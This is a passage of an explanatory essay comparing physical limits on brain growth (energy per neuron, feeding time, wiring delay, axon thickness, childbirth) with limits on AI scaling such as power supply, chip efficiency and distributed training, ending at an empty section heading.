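In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) divided the brain's total glucose use by its number of neurons in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold across the six species and showed no trend with brain size. The average was about 6 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels) per billion neurons per day.

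At that price, 86 billion neurons cost 516 kcal a day. Since a kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, the brain's power consumption is

516 × 4,184 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 25 watts

Doubling the number of neurons would double the brain's energy use to 1,032 kcal a day. The extra 516 kcal is about 129 grams of glucose, which someone who lives near a supermarket can easily get.

The figure for energy use per neuron is an average over very different neurons. Neurons in the cortex use nearly 20 times as much energy as those in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that contains about 80 percent of all neurons. Herculano-Houzel's figures imply that the cortex accounts for about half of the human brain's energy use with less than a fifth of its neurons. Doubling only the cortex would therefore require about another 250 kcal a day, while adding the same number of neurons to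 the cerebellum would take much less. Six species are also a small sample from which to infer a rule for all mammals.

### Did smaller guts pay for larger brains?

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain why mammals with large brains for their size do not have correspondingly high resting metabolic rates. If the body's total energy use is fixed, a larger brain has to take energy from another organ that uses a lot of it. Aiello and Wheeler thought that this organ was the gut, which is smaller in humans than expected for a primate of our size. A small gut requires food that is easy to digest, so the hypothesis ties brain growth to a better diet.

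Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested whether larger brains go with smaller guts in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After accounting for body fat, which varies a lot between animals and uses little energy, they found no such tendency for the gut or any other organ. The scientist Martin concludes in National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* that "we can now say goodbye to the expensive gut hypothesis." Aiello and Wheeler reply that their proposal was about humans and that their original paper allowed for other ways to meet the brain's energy needs. That is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because humans are a single case.

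Results from other animals are mixed. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) reports that other studies found no trade-off between brain and gut in birds or bats. The paper itself found a statistically clear but tiny one in 54 species of cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika. In its equation, the logarithm of brain mass falls by 0.013 for each unit increase in the logarithm of gut length, so a fish with a gut twice as long would have a brain only about 1 percent smaller. BioTechniques' *The burden of being brainy* describes a comparison of 30 species of elephant fish, some with brains as large for their bodies as ours, that found no strong link between brain size and other organs.

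The best evidence for a direct trade-off comes from an experiment in which researchers bred guppies for larger brains. The fish also developed smaller guts and had fewer offspring. Unlike a comparison between species, selective breeding shows that enlarging the brain can cause these changes, at least in guppies.

Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik, who both worked on the mammal study, proposed a broader account, the expensive-brain hypothesis. An animal can pay for a larger brain by taking in more energy or by spending less on anything else, including muscle, movement, fat and reproduction. This accommodates the mixed results. *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, for example, reports that female pipefish with larger brains carry less fat around their organs. The breadth of the hypothesis is also its weakness, since a researcher who finds no saving in one organ can always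 look for it in another. Tsuboi and colleagues did make specific predictions, and the results were divided. Cichlids with larger brains laid larger eggs and cared for their young for longer, as predicted, but they did not lay fewer eggs. (The developing human brain is costlier still relative to the body, with its share of resting energy use peaking at about 66 percent in childhood according to *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*.)

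### How many hours can a primate eat?

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, asked how large a brain an animal could support on raw food if it spent a given number of hours a day eating. From the body masses and feeding times of 11 primate species, they estimated that larger primates take in more energy per hour, but only roughly in proportion to the square root of their body mass. A body's energy needs grow faster than that. With M as body mass in kilograms and N as billions of neurons, an animal breaks even when

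hours × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6N

The left side is food eaten per day in kcal. On the right are the cost of the body, from a standard formula for resting energy use, and the cost of the brain. At first, a larger body helps to support more neurons, because it allows faster eating. Beyond a certain size, the body's own needs use up the gain, and every further kilogram leaves less for the brain. The model gives these maximums:

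| Hours of feeding per day | Most neurons affordable | Body mass at that maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

Gorillas usually feed for almost eight hours a day and occasionally for ten, which Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel treat as the practical limit. A gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons for its brain to make up 2 percent of its body mass, as ours does. Those neurons would use 733 kcal a day, which would take another two hours and twelve minutes of feeding to obtain.

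For a person weighing 70 kilograms, the equation gives about 1,690 kcal a day for the body and 516 for the brain. On an ape's diet, that person would take in about 237 kcal per hour and would have to eat for 9.3 hours a day. With twice as many neurons, they would need 11.5 hours. Early hominins such as *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo habilis* would have needed 7.3 to 7.5 hours, close to living apes, whereas *H. erectus* would have needed more than eight. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *H. erectus* probably overcame the limit by cooking, which makes food easier to chew and digest and frees time for other activities. This supports an older proposal by the primatologist Richard Wrangham.

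The model reproduces the feeding times of living apes quite well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel used those feeding times to estimate how fast primates eat. The more serious question is whether hominins were restricted to an ape's rate of intake. In *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016) point out that the primates behind the estimate ate mainly plants and fruit. They rebuilt the model so that foraging efficiency could vary. By their equation, a 70-kilogram person who obtained 500 kcal per hour could support 100 billion neurons with about six hours of foraging (they say five). Meat, fat or better tools could have raised efficiency. National Geographic likewise observed that the 2012 analysis could not distinguish between meat and cooking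 as the source of the extra energy.

The dates are also a problem for the idea that cooking made larger brains possible. Cornélio and colleagues classify the remains at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, between 790,000 and 690,000 years old, as the earliest strong evidence that hominins controlled fire. By then *H. erectus* in Java already had a brain about twice the size of an australopith's. Hominins may have cooked earlier, since traces of older fires may not have survived, but the archaeological evidence for it is thin. Cornélio and colleagues also report that cooking beef did not increase the energy mice got from it, but that experiment has little bearing on the roots and other tough plant foods that hominins might have cooked.

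Whichever food was responsible, the feeding-time model is most useful for explaining why brains were hard to fuel on an ape's diet. It does not show that 86 billion neurons was the most a hominin could sustain, because the limit rises whenever the diet improves.

### A larger energy budget

People also use more energy than other apes. After adjustment for body size and physical activity, they use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. A chimpanzee's brain has about 28 billion neurons and, at 6 kcal per billion, uses 168 kcal a day, about 350 less than a human brain. The extra 400 kcal or so that people use is therefore enough to supply the human brain's extra 350 without any reduction in the gut.

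Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans’ unique metabolism*, examined how humans manage this. They compared each species' energy use with the amount expected for an average mammal of the same size and body composition in the same climate. A ratio of 1 means the species uses as much energy as expected.

| | At rest | In activity | Total |
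|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Hadza hunter-gatherers, Tanzania | 1.64 | 1.24 | 1.42 |

Chimpanzees use a lot of energy at rest and make up for it by moving relatively little. The Hadza use more energy than chimpanzees both at rest and in activity. All the energy a body uses eventually becomes heat, and Yegian and colleagues think humans escaped the trade-off between the two partly by getting better at shedding heat, for example by sweating. The chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries, where they had less reason to move, but Yegian and colleagues calculate that even if wild chimpanzees were 50 percent more active, their activity score would be only 0.74. The comparison at rest is less certain because the Hadza's resting energy use is an estimate from body mass.

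The higher human metabolic rate counts against the view that energy alone ended brain growth. Hominins had already enlarged their energy budget, apparently more than once. If still larger brains had brought in enough extra food or saved enough lives, the budget might have grown again. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, make a related point when they class energy as a constraint that animals had to overcome to evolve large brains, rather than a reason for evolving them.

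Plentiful food might allow brains to start growing again, but most populations have had it for only a few generations, far too short a time for any growth to show.

### What energy means for an AI developer

One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power 40 million brains at 25 watts each. This is a comparison of power and not ability, but it illustrates how much energy AI companies can assemble. In July 2025 Meta announced plans for a one-gigawatt site called Prometheus, due in 2026, and another called Hyperion that could grow to five gigawatts, enough for 200 million brains. A body could never have increased its energy supply this much, since even a hominin who found twice as much food would have had to chew, digest and burn it.

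Energy is a fairly small part of an AI developer's costs. If electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour, powering a one-gigawatt site for a year would cost about $526 million. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in August 2025 that building such a site costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Spread over five years, the lower figure is $10 billion a year, about 19 times the electricity bill. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the combined annual cost by only about 5 percent. For an animal, however, energy is a large part of the total burden of having a brain.

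Getting enough power quickly is the harder problem. New power stations, transmission lines and grid connections can take years, so some developers have installed their own generators, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. The supply of advanced chips can also cause delays, because only a few factories can make them. If each round of improvement in an intelligence explosion needed a larger power station, the rounds could not come faster than people or machines could build the stations.

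Growth in the power used for training AI could not continue for long at its recent pace either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that the power needed for the largest training runs, which produce models from data, was more than doubling every year. The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3,500 gigawatts. If a training run needed one gigawatt and that requirement doubled every year, it would exceed the world's average generation within twelve years. Long before then, AI developers would be competing with every other user of electricity, and energy would no longer be a minor part of their costs.

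Interruptions to the energy supply are much less dangerous to an AI system than to a brain. A model's stored numbers survive a power failure, and developers save copies during training so that they can resume from the last one. They can also pause some work when the grid is short of electricity. Hominins could not evolve brains larger than they could feed during a famine, whereas a developer can size a data centre for ordinary conditions and accept occasional stoppages.

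AI is at a disadvantage, though, when a problem needs more thought. Hard thinking adds only about 5 percent to a brain's energy use, but a language model that generates ten times as much text while working on a problem uses roughly ten times as much energy on it. When developers improve results by letting a model reason for longer, each improvement therefore takes more power or ties up chips that could have done other work.

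### Getting more from the same power

The amount of useful work an AI system does can be split into three parts:

useful work per second = power × calculations per joule × useful work per calculation

Raising the first factor requires more electricity. Raising the second requires more efficient chips, which can use an existing building and grid connection. Better software, including better training methods, can raise the third without any change to the hardware.

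Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips was improving by about 40 percent a year. Energy use per neuron varies by about the same percentage across all six of Herculano-Houzel's species, whose ancestors separated tens of millions of years ago. The amount of calculation a neuron does can vary, so selection may have made neurons more useful without reducing their energy use. Still, her data show no sign that selection reduced the energy use of neurons in large brains, whereas engineers have kept finding ways to calculate with less energy.

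Communication takes a lot of energy in chips, as it does in brains. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives the energy needed to add two 32-bit numbers as about 20 femtojoules (million-billionths of a joule), and the energy needed to fetch them from memory as about 1.3 nanojoules (billionths of a joule), roughly 64,000 times as much. Programmers can reduce the energy used for fetching, without new power stations and often without new chips, by using each number many times once it has reached the chip. If every pair of numbers took part in a thousand additions, fetching would take only about 64 times as much energy as adding, leaving aside the smaller amount needed to move numbers within the chip.

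Software has improved at least as fast as chips. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a fixed supply of power and chips could after a year do the equivalent of 2.8 times as much training (2^(12/8)). Researchers need compute, and therefore energy, to find these improvements, but every existing machine can then use them without drawing more power.

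Energy therefore limits AI too, but in a different way. Brains and AI both need energy because physical systems use it to process and move information. But an animal's brain could use only the energy the animal got each day by foraging, while an AI developer can buy more but has to pay for it and wait for construction. That wait could slow an intelligence explosion that relied on ever more hardware, but it would slow one that relied on better software much less.

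## Do wiring and signal delay limit brains and AI alike?

A bigger brain needs more food and longer connections. Longer connections increase the conduction delay, the time a signal takes to travel along a nerve fibre or a cable. Faster fibres can make up for the extra distance, but they are thicker, so they leave less room in the skull for everything else. AI systems face a version of this problem, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results.

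### Why fast nerve fibres are thick

A neuron sends its spikes along an axon, a fibre that may be more than ten centimetres long if it links distant parts of the brain. When channels open at one point on a bare axon, ions flow in and create a current along the inside of the fibre. The current raises the voltage of the next stretch of membrane, which opens the channels there and renews the spike, and this repeats along the whole axon. Current flows more easily through a thicker axon and reaches further before it leaks away, so spikes travel faster, but their speed rises only with the square root of the diameter. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling the width of an axon makes its signals only about 40 percent faster and doubles the energy they use.

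Many long axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator with small gaps. The insulation keeps current from leaking, so the axon has to regenerate the spike only at the gaps. Myelinated fibres conduct much faster than bare ones of the same width, and their speed rises roughly in proportion to their diameter. Fast fibres still take up a lot of space, because a fibre's volume rises with the square of its diameter. Doubling the speed of a myelinated fibre makes it about four times as bulky, whereas a bare fibre would have to become four times as wide, and so sixteen times as bulky.

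*Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites research showing that the fastest fibres carry signals across the cortex in one to five milliseconds. Only a few fibres are that fast, and a brain made entirely of them would be enormous.

### What constant delay would cost

Suppose that a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape. Distances within it grow by the cube root of two, so each path becomes 1.26 times as long. For signals to arrive as promptly as before, a myelinated fibre has to be 1.26 times as fast and therefore 1.26 times as thick. Its volume changes by a factor of

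1.26 (length) × 1.26² (cross-section) = 2

If the larger brain has twice as many neurons, it also has twice as many fibres. White matter then takes up four times as much space, while grey matter only doubles.

This calculation assumes that neurons stay the same size, that each one sends out as many long fibres as before, and that those fibres run to proportionally distant places. It also understates the problem. If white matter quadruples, the whole brain more than doubles, which lengthens the paths again and requires still thicker fibres. Let f be the share of the brain that is white matter at the start, n the factor by which the number of neurons increases, and v the factor by which the brain's volume increases. Each fibre's volume then grows by v, so

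v = (1 − f)n + fnv, which gives v = (1 − f)n / (1 − fn)

White matter makes up about 35 percent of the human brain. Doubling the number of neurons without slowing communication or reducing the number of long connections per neuron would therefore make the brain 4.3 times as large. With about 2.9 times as many neurons, no brain of any size could meet both conditions.

Hofman compared these volumes across anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans). White matter increases with brain volume to the power of 1.241, and grey matter to the power of 0.985, so doubling brain volume multiplies white matter by 2.36 and grey matter by 1.98. The increase in white matter is far below the fourfold increase that constant delay would require. It is also slightly below the 2.52-fold increase (an exponent of 1.33) needed for twice as many fibres of the same thickness, each 1.26 times as long. Larger primate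 brains must therefore have fewer long fibres per neuron, or fibres that reach less far relative to brain size. Even so, the share of white matter rises from 9 percent in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, to 35 percent in humans.

A more general formula comes from Karbowski, in *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex*:

white matter ÷ grey matter ∝ (grey matter)^−0.1 × K³ × Q^1.5 ÷ τ²

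Here K is the number of areas in the cortex, Q is the probability that two areas connect directly, and τ is the average delay between areas. Halving the delay would require four times as much white matter for the same grey matter, and doubling the number of areas would require eight times as much. A brain would presumably work best with many areas, dense connections and short delays, but it has no room for all three. In Karbowski's analysis, the probability that two areas connect hardly depends on brain size, but the probability that two neurons connect falls by about 43 percent each time grey matter doubles.

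### Hofman's size limit

Hofman argues that the brain's processing power would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cm³, two to three times today's, and that larger brains would be less efficient. The figure comes from a subtraction. Hofman extended the trends for white and grey matter to brains larger than any primate's and subtracted both from the total, which leaves the space for everything outside the cortex, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. This remainder reaches its maximum of 366 cm³ in a brain of 3,575 cm³. Together with the two exponents, that is enough information to reconstruct the model:

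remainder = V − 0.063 V^1.241 − 0.503 V^0.985

where V is brain volume in cubic centimetres. The model gives these volumes, also in cm³:

| Whole brain | White matter | Grey matter | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 (today) | 483 | 610 | 257 |
| 2,700 | 1,142 | 1,207 | 351 |
| 3,575 | 1,618 | 1,591 | 366 |
| 5,000 | 2,453 | 2,214 | 333 |
| 8,750 | 4,912 | 3,843 | about 0 |

The reconstruction also reproduces Hofman's absolute upper limit of about 8,750 cm³, where the cortex and its wiring would fill the whole brain.

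The model doesn't measure processing power. Its peak is where the space outside the cortex is largest, and the cortex would keep growing beyond it. At 3,575 cm³, a brain would have 2.6 times as much cortical grey matter as ours. The peak would limit ability only if the structures outside the cortex were the bottleneck, and Hofman gives no measurement showing that they would be.

The model also conflicts with Hofman's report that the cerebellum alone makes up 10 to 15 percent of the brain in different groups of mammals. At the supposed peak, the cerebellum, the brain stem and everything else outside the cortex would together make up only 10 percent of the brain. If the cerebellum kept its usual proportion, the trends would have to change before brains reached that size.

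The location of the peak is uncertain too, because the curve is flat near the top. Hofman gives a margin of 0.020 on the exponent for white matter. Changing the exponent by that much either way, while keeping the values for today's brain fixed, moves the peak to about 3,100 or 4,200 cm³. The limit also cannot apply to brains in general, since an elephant's brain weighs about five kilograms.

Two other models that Hofman describes put the best size somewhat lower. Prothero and Sundsten calculated that the total area of the openings through which fibres enter the folds of the cortex would be greatest in a brain of 2,800 cm³. Cochrane and colleagues modelled how much a brain can process per unit of time, based on its connectivity and signal speed. They found that the optimum is about twice today's volume and that the human brain is 20 to 30 percent below the best achievable performance.

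If any of these estimates is right, human brains stopped growing well short of the limit. Wiring could still have helped stop their growth. In the model by Cochrane and colleagues, doubling the brain would improve its processing by only 25 to 43 percent (1 ÷ 0.8 and 1 ÷ 0.7), yet nearly twice as much grey matter would need nearly twice as much food. The need for extra food could therefore outweigh the benefit of further growth long before performance peaked. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, told Scientific American that he expects diminishing returns and doubts that there is a hard limit.

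### How brains save on wiring

Folding is one way to shorten connections. The human cortex has an area of about 2,000 cm², while a mouse brain enlarged to human size without any change in shape would have a cortex of only 480 cm². Folding so large a sheet brings its regions closer together than they would be if it were spread out. The placement of regions also affects the length of connections. Karbowski reports that 11 areas at the front of the macaque brain lie in the arrangement that requires the least wiring, out of almost 40 million (11!) possible arrangements.

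Brains also do without most possible connections. If each of U units had its own fibre to every other unit, the brain would need U(U − 1) fibres, or 90 for ten units and almost a million for a thousand. Instead, neurons form modules with many internal connections and few to other modules. Hofman estimates that a module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others. A signal can then get from any module to any other in about two steps.

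In 1994, Ringo and colleagues proposed that delay also explains why the brain's hemispheres specialise in different tasks. Suppose a task needs twenty exchanges between two groups of neurons. If the groups are in different hemispheres and each exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the exchanges take 200 milliseconds in total, but if the groups are in the same hemisphere and each exchange takes 2 milliseconds, the total is 40. Language might therefore develop mainly on one side, because speaking depends on fast sequences of operations. Ringo and colleagues called this a conjecture, and it can't be the full explanation, since the brains of fish and chicks also differ between the two sides even though they are small.

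These savings seem to reduce mental performance. Scientific American describes a 2009 study by Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues that found higher IQ in people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas. Another study, of 29 people, found better working memory in those with more direct and faster communication. These are correlations, and the second sample is small, but they fit the idea that long connections are useful and that brains can't support many of them.

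Primates also have the advantage that their neurons stay small as their brains grow. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent brain that doubles in mass gains only 60 percent more neurons. By that rule, a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human. The size at which wiring becomes a serious problem therefore depends on how the brain is built, and has changed during evolution.

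### Why axons cannot get much thinner

Thinner axons would let neurons sit closer together, so signals would travel shorter distances. Faisal and Laughlin investigated what limits how thin axons can be. The channels in an axon's membrane open and close partly at random, because heat jostles them. In a thick axon, current from one accidental opening spreads out and has little effect. A thin axon has much more internal resistance, so the current stays near the channel and may raise the voltage enough to trigger a spike even though the neuron sent no signal.

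Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, simulated bare axons with diameters from 0.025 to 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Below 0.1 micrometres, a single ion channel could set off a spike, and false spikes occurred more than five times a second. Doubling or halving the channel density did not change this threshold. The thinnest known axons are also about 0.1 micrometres wide, which suggests that selection has already made them about as thin as they can be.

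The simulation used a temperature of 6.3°C, far below that of a mammal's brain, but later work supports the same idea. *Axon size matters* describes a model by Faisal, White and Laughlin in which false spikes in both rat and squid axons become exponentially more frequent as the axons get thinner. Laughlin later put the limit somewhat higher, at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. The problem largely disappears in axons above 0.5 micrometres, which conduct spikes reliably, according to *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*.

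The limit on how thin axons can be takes up a good deal of space in the brain, since halving an axon's width would free three-quarters of its volume. Ion channels that were harder to open would produce fewer false spikes, but neurons would need more energy to operate them. Transistors have a similar problem. When the smallest were 22 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, Scientific American expected them to become unpredictable at about 10, because a single boron atom more or less would then matter. Chipmakers have since avoided much of that problem by changing the transistor's shape and using very little boron in the part that switches, whereas natural selection has to work with the ion channels that animals already have.

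### Signals between chips

A signal moving at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to travel along a 10-centimetre axon. Light in an optical fibre would cover about 2,000 kilometres in that time, because it travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, as Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Optical fibres don't have to be thick to be fast, and there is plenty of room for them between buildings.

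But chips also work much faster than neurons. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so the delay along the axon lasts as long as about ten spikes. A chip running at two billion cycles per second completes 10,000 cycles in the 5 microseconds that light takes to travel a kilometre. Even short delays can therefore waste a lot of a chip's time if it often has to wait for results from other chips.

Training involves many such waits. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. The chips can work on different parts of the batch at the same time, but in conventional training they must combine their results before the next step, which starts from the adjusted parameters. Within each step, data must also pass through the model's layers one after another, first forwards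 and then backwards. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but once a batch is large enough for the chips to calculate accurately how the parameters should change, adding more text to it helps little.

### How large can a training run get?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated when these waits would become a problem for the hardware of the time. They considered a model with 100 blocks, each containing two large matrix multiplications, so going forwards and backwards through the model takes 400 multiplications in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, including the time to pass on the result, one training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips are used.

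A developer could run about 2.2 billion such steps in three months. With 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each batch, the model could train on about 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. That would be enough for a model with 430 trillion parameters, under the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about 2 × 10^31 arithmetic operations. The developer could not complete a larger run in three months, no matter how many chips it bought.

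Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected a softer limit much earlier, at about 2 × 10^28 operations, when moving data within and between chips would begin to leave much of the hardware idle. A developer could still exceed this limit by adding chips, but each chip would do less.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued from Grok 4, runs would reach the softer limit in late 2027 and the absolute one in early 2032. Companies often keep secret how much compute they use, so larger runs may already have taken place.

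Both limits depend heavily on the assumptions. The absolute limit is proportional to

(batch size × training time ÷ (number of layers × delay per multiplication))²

so cutting the delay to a tenth would allow runs a hundred times as large. Batch size is the most uncertain quantity. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the largest useful batch grows slowly as training runs get bigger. When they used a faster growth rate that the AI company DeepSeek had reported, the softer limit rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 operations, although they considered this optimistic. They also calculated that a run of 10^30 operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices, so developers might run out of money before they reached the absolute limit.

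### Training across several sites

Since then, researchers have made more progress in reducing the need for chips to communicate than in speeding up their signals. Google has already trained Gemini across multiple sites, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster of chips, according to the web notes *multicluster training*. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that a 10-gigawatt training run could use 23 sites linked by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network.

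A method called DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In the original version, fast sites still had to wait for slow ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed most of that waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the model into 24 fragments and had each site send one fragment per step to a central program, which combined whatever versions had arrived and sent back the result. Training continued for about two steps while a fragment was in transit. Delays between regions are often 20 milliseconds or more, according to Nvidia, but they don't slow training if they fit within those two steps.

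Models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well with this method as with conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed a connection of 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. Google's researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over similar distances. The largest models have far more parameters, so these results don't establish how well the method works for them, though Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that its quality relative to conventional training improved with scale.

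Letting sites get out of sync can make the model worse. In one experiment, some sites used slower chips than others. When the central program combined fragments as soon as any one site had sent data, the model's average score on tasks involving images was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when it waited for every site. Waiting briefly for more sites raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

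Sites can also send less precise updates. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre. A very small network learned almost as well when each number in an update took 5 bits instead of the usual 16, which tripled the rate at which the link could carry updates. The network also tolerated losing the connection in 2 percent of rounds. In the early training of a language model with 70 million parameters, one bit per number was enough. However, an error rate of one in a million ended the run when the errors affected the few bits that set the scale for whole blocks of numbers. Both models were tiny by current standards, and Reddy did not test a language model late in training, when it might need more precise updates.

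Distance is therefore a much weaker constraint on AI than it seemed in 2024. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes training leading models over ordinary internet connections as technically feasible. It mainly doubts that anyone outside the big companies will gather enough chips this decade. But with these methods, each site still has to finish each layer and each training step before starting the next, so the absolute limit remains unless batches get larger, models get shallower or individual operations get faster.

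Wiring and signal delay also limit AI, but in a different way. Signals take time to cross any physical system, and some calculations have to wait for the results of others. In a brain, faster signals require thicker fibres, which compete with neurons for space and lengthen the paths between them, so each addition makes the next one less useful. AI developers can add cables without crowding out chips, and they can change the training method so that distant chips communicate less often. If each round of recursive self-improvement required a much larger model, training steps that must run in sequence could eventually slow the rounds down. Delay would be much less of an obstacle to running more copies of an existing model on separate research problems, since those copies would rarely need to wait for one another.

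## Do birth, growth and learning time limit brains and AI alike?

A human brain has to pass through the mother's pelvis, grow for years on food that other people provide, and learn most of what it knows. All of this could get harder as brains get larger. An AI system doesn't have to be born, but developing one costs a great deal before it is useful, and training a large one takes months.

### The obstetrical dilemma

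Hominins walked upright at least four million years ago, long before their brains had grown much. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that walking and brain size later came into conflict, because upright walking favoured a small pelvis while large-headed babies needed a large birth canal. He called this the obstetrical dilemma. Washburn thought evolution had solved it by making babies less mature at birth, as Grunstra, Betti and colleagues explain in *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023). A human newborn's brain is less than 30 percent of its adult size, compared with about 40 percent for a chimpanzee's, and human newborns are correspondingly helpless.

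Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) dispute much of this in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (altriciality is helplessness at birth). They compared 21 primate species and found that human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected from the mother's body mass, so women do not give birth early by primate standards. A human newborn's brain is small only relative to an adult's, and is 47 percent larger than a newborn gorilla's.

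They also doubt that a wider pelvis makes walking less efficient. When one foot is off the ground, muscles at the side of the other hip keep the trunk from tipping. In older models, these muscles must work harder if the hip joints are further apart. But in a study of 15 men and women, the distance between the joints did not predict the load on the muscles, because small differences in how people move compensated for the wider spacing. Dunsworth and colleagues calculate that a baby born with 40 percent of its adult brain size, like a chimpanzee, would need a birth canal less than 3 centimetres wider, which is within the range of women's pelvises today. They assumed a newborn brain of 640 cm³, but 40 percent of a 1,350 cm³ adult brain is only 540 cm³, so the extra width might be smaller still.

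Grunstra and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss the idea that wider hips make walking take more energy. One study that found no effect tested recreational runners, who were unlikely to include people with hips badly suited to running. When Grunstra's team reanalysed simulations of 23 women's muscles, energy use rose slightly with hip width.

A wide birth canal also makes it harder for the muscles across the bottom of the pelvis to hold up the internal organs in an upright body. Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, used a neural network to measure the pelvis in scans of 31,115 British adults aged 40 to 80, and found 180 places in the genome associated with its proportions. Women with wider canals were more likely to have a genital prolapse, in which organs sag out of position. Genes for narrower canals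 tended to go with labour obstructed by the mother's pelvis (a genetic correlation of −0.4 between canal width and obstruction). People with larger canals walked a little more slowly and had more arthritis of the hip, but less back pain. All these effects are modest.

Fossils also suggest that the size of the birth canal depends more on support for the organs than on walking. Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, reconstructed the pelvises of a Neanderthal infant and a young Neanderthal woman. The parts important for childbirth are much alike in Neanderthal and living women, but the parts important for walking differ. If walking had fixed the size of the birth canal, we would expect both sets of parts to have changed together. However, the adult comparison includes only three Neanderthals.

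### Does the mother's metabolism decide when birth happens?

Dunsworth and colleagues propose that a mother gives birth when the fetus is about to need more energy than she can supply. People can rarely sustain more than 2 to 2.5 times their basal metabolic rate, the energy the body uses at complete rest. In Dunsworth and colleagues' data, pregnant women reach twice the basal rate by the sixth month and then level off, while the fetus's energy needs keep rising. Another month of pregnancy would take the mother past 2.1 times her basal rate, which the researchers treat as her limit.

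The evidence that a mother's energy use levels off before birth comes from one study of 12 British women. In *Take it to the limit*, Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) collected 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries and found that average energy use kept rising until birth. In four of the studies it exceeded 2.1 times the basal rate. Energy use varied considerably between the studies, but the timing of birth did not vary with it. Cordey and colleagues also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms to push its mother over the limit in week 40, which is far more than most babies weigh.

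Mothers also reach their highest sustained energy use while breastfeeding, not during pregnancy, as *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* points out. The placenta could still be a bottleneck even if the mother has energy to spare, but Cordey and colleagues cite evidence that it passes on fats quickly, and many mothers supply twins. The mother's metabolism is unlikely to set the date of birth on its own, though *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* still lists it alongside the pelvis as a constraint on birth.

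### Why difficult births persist

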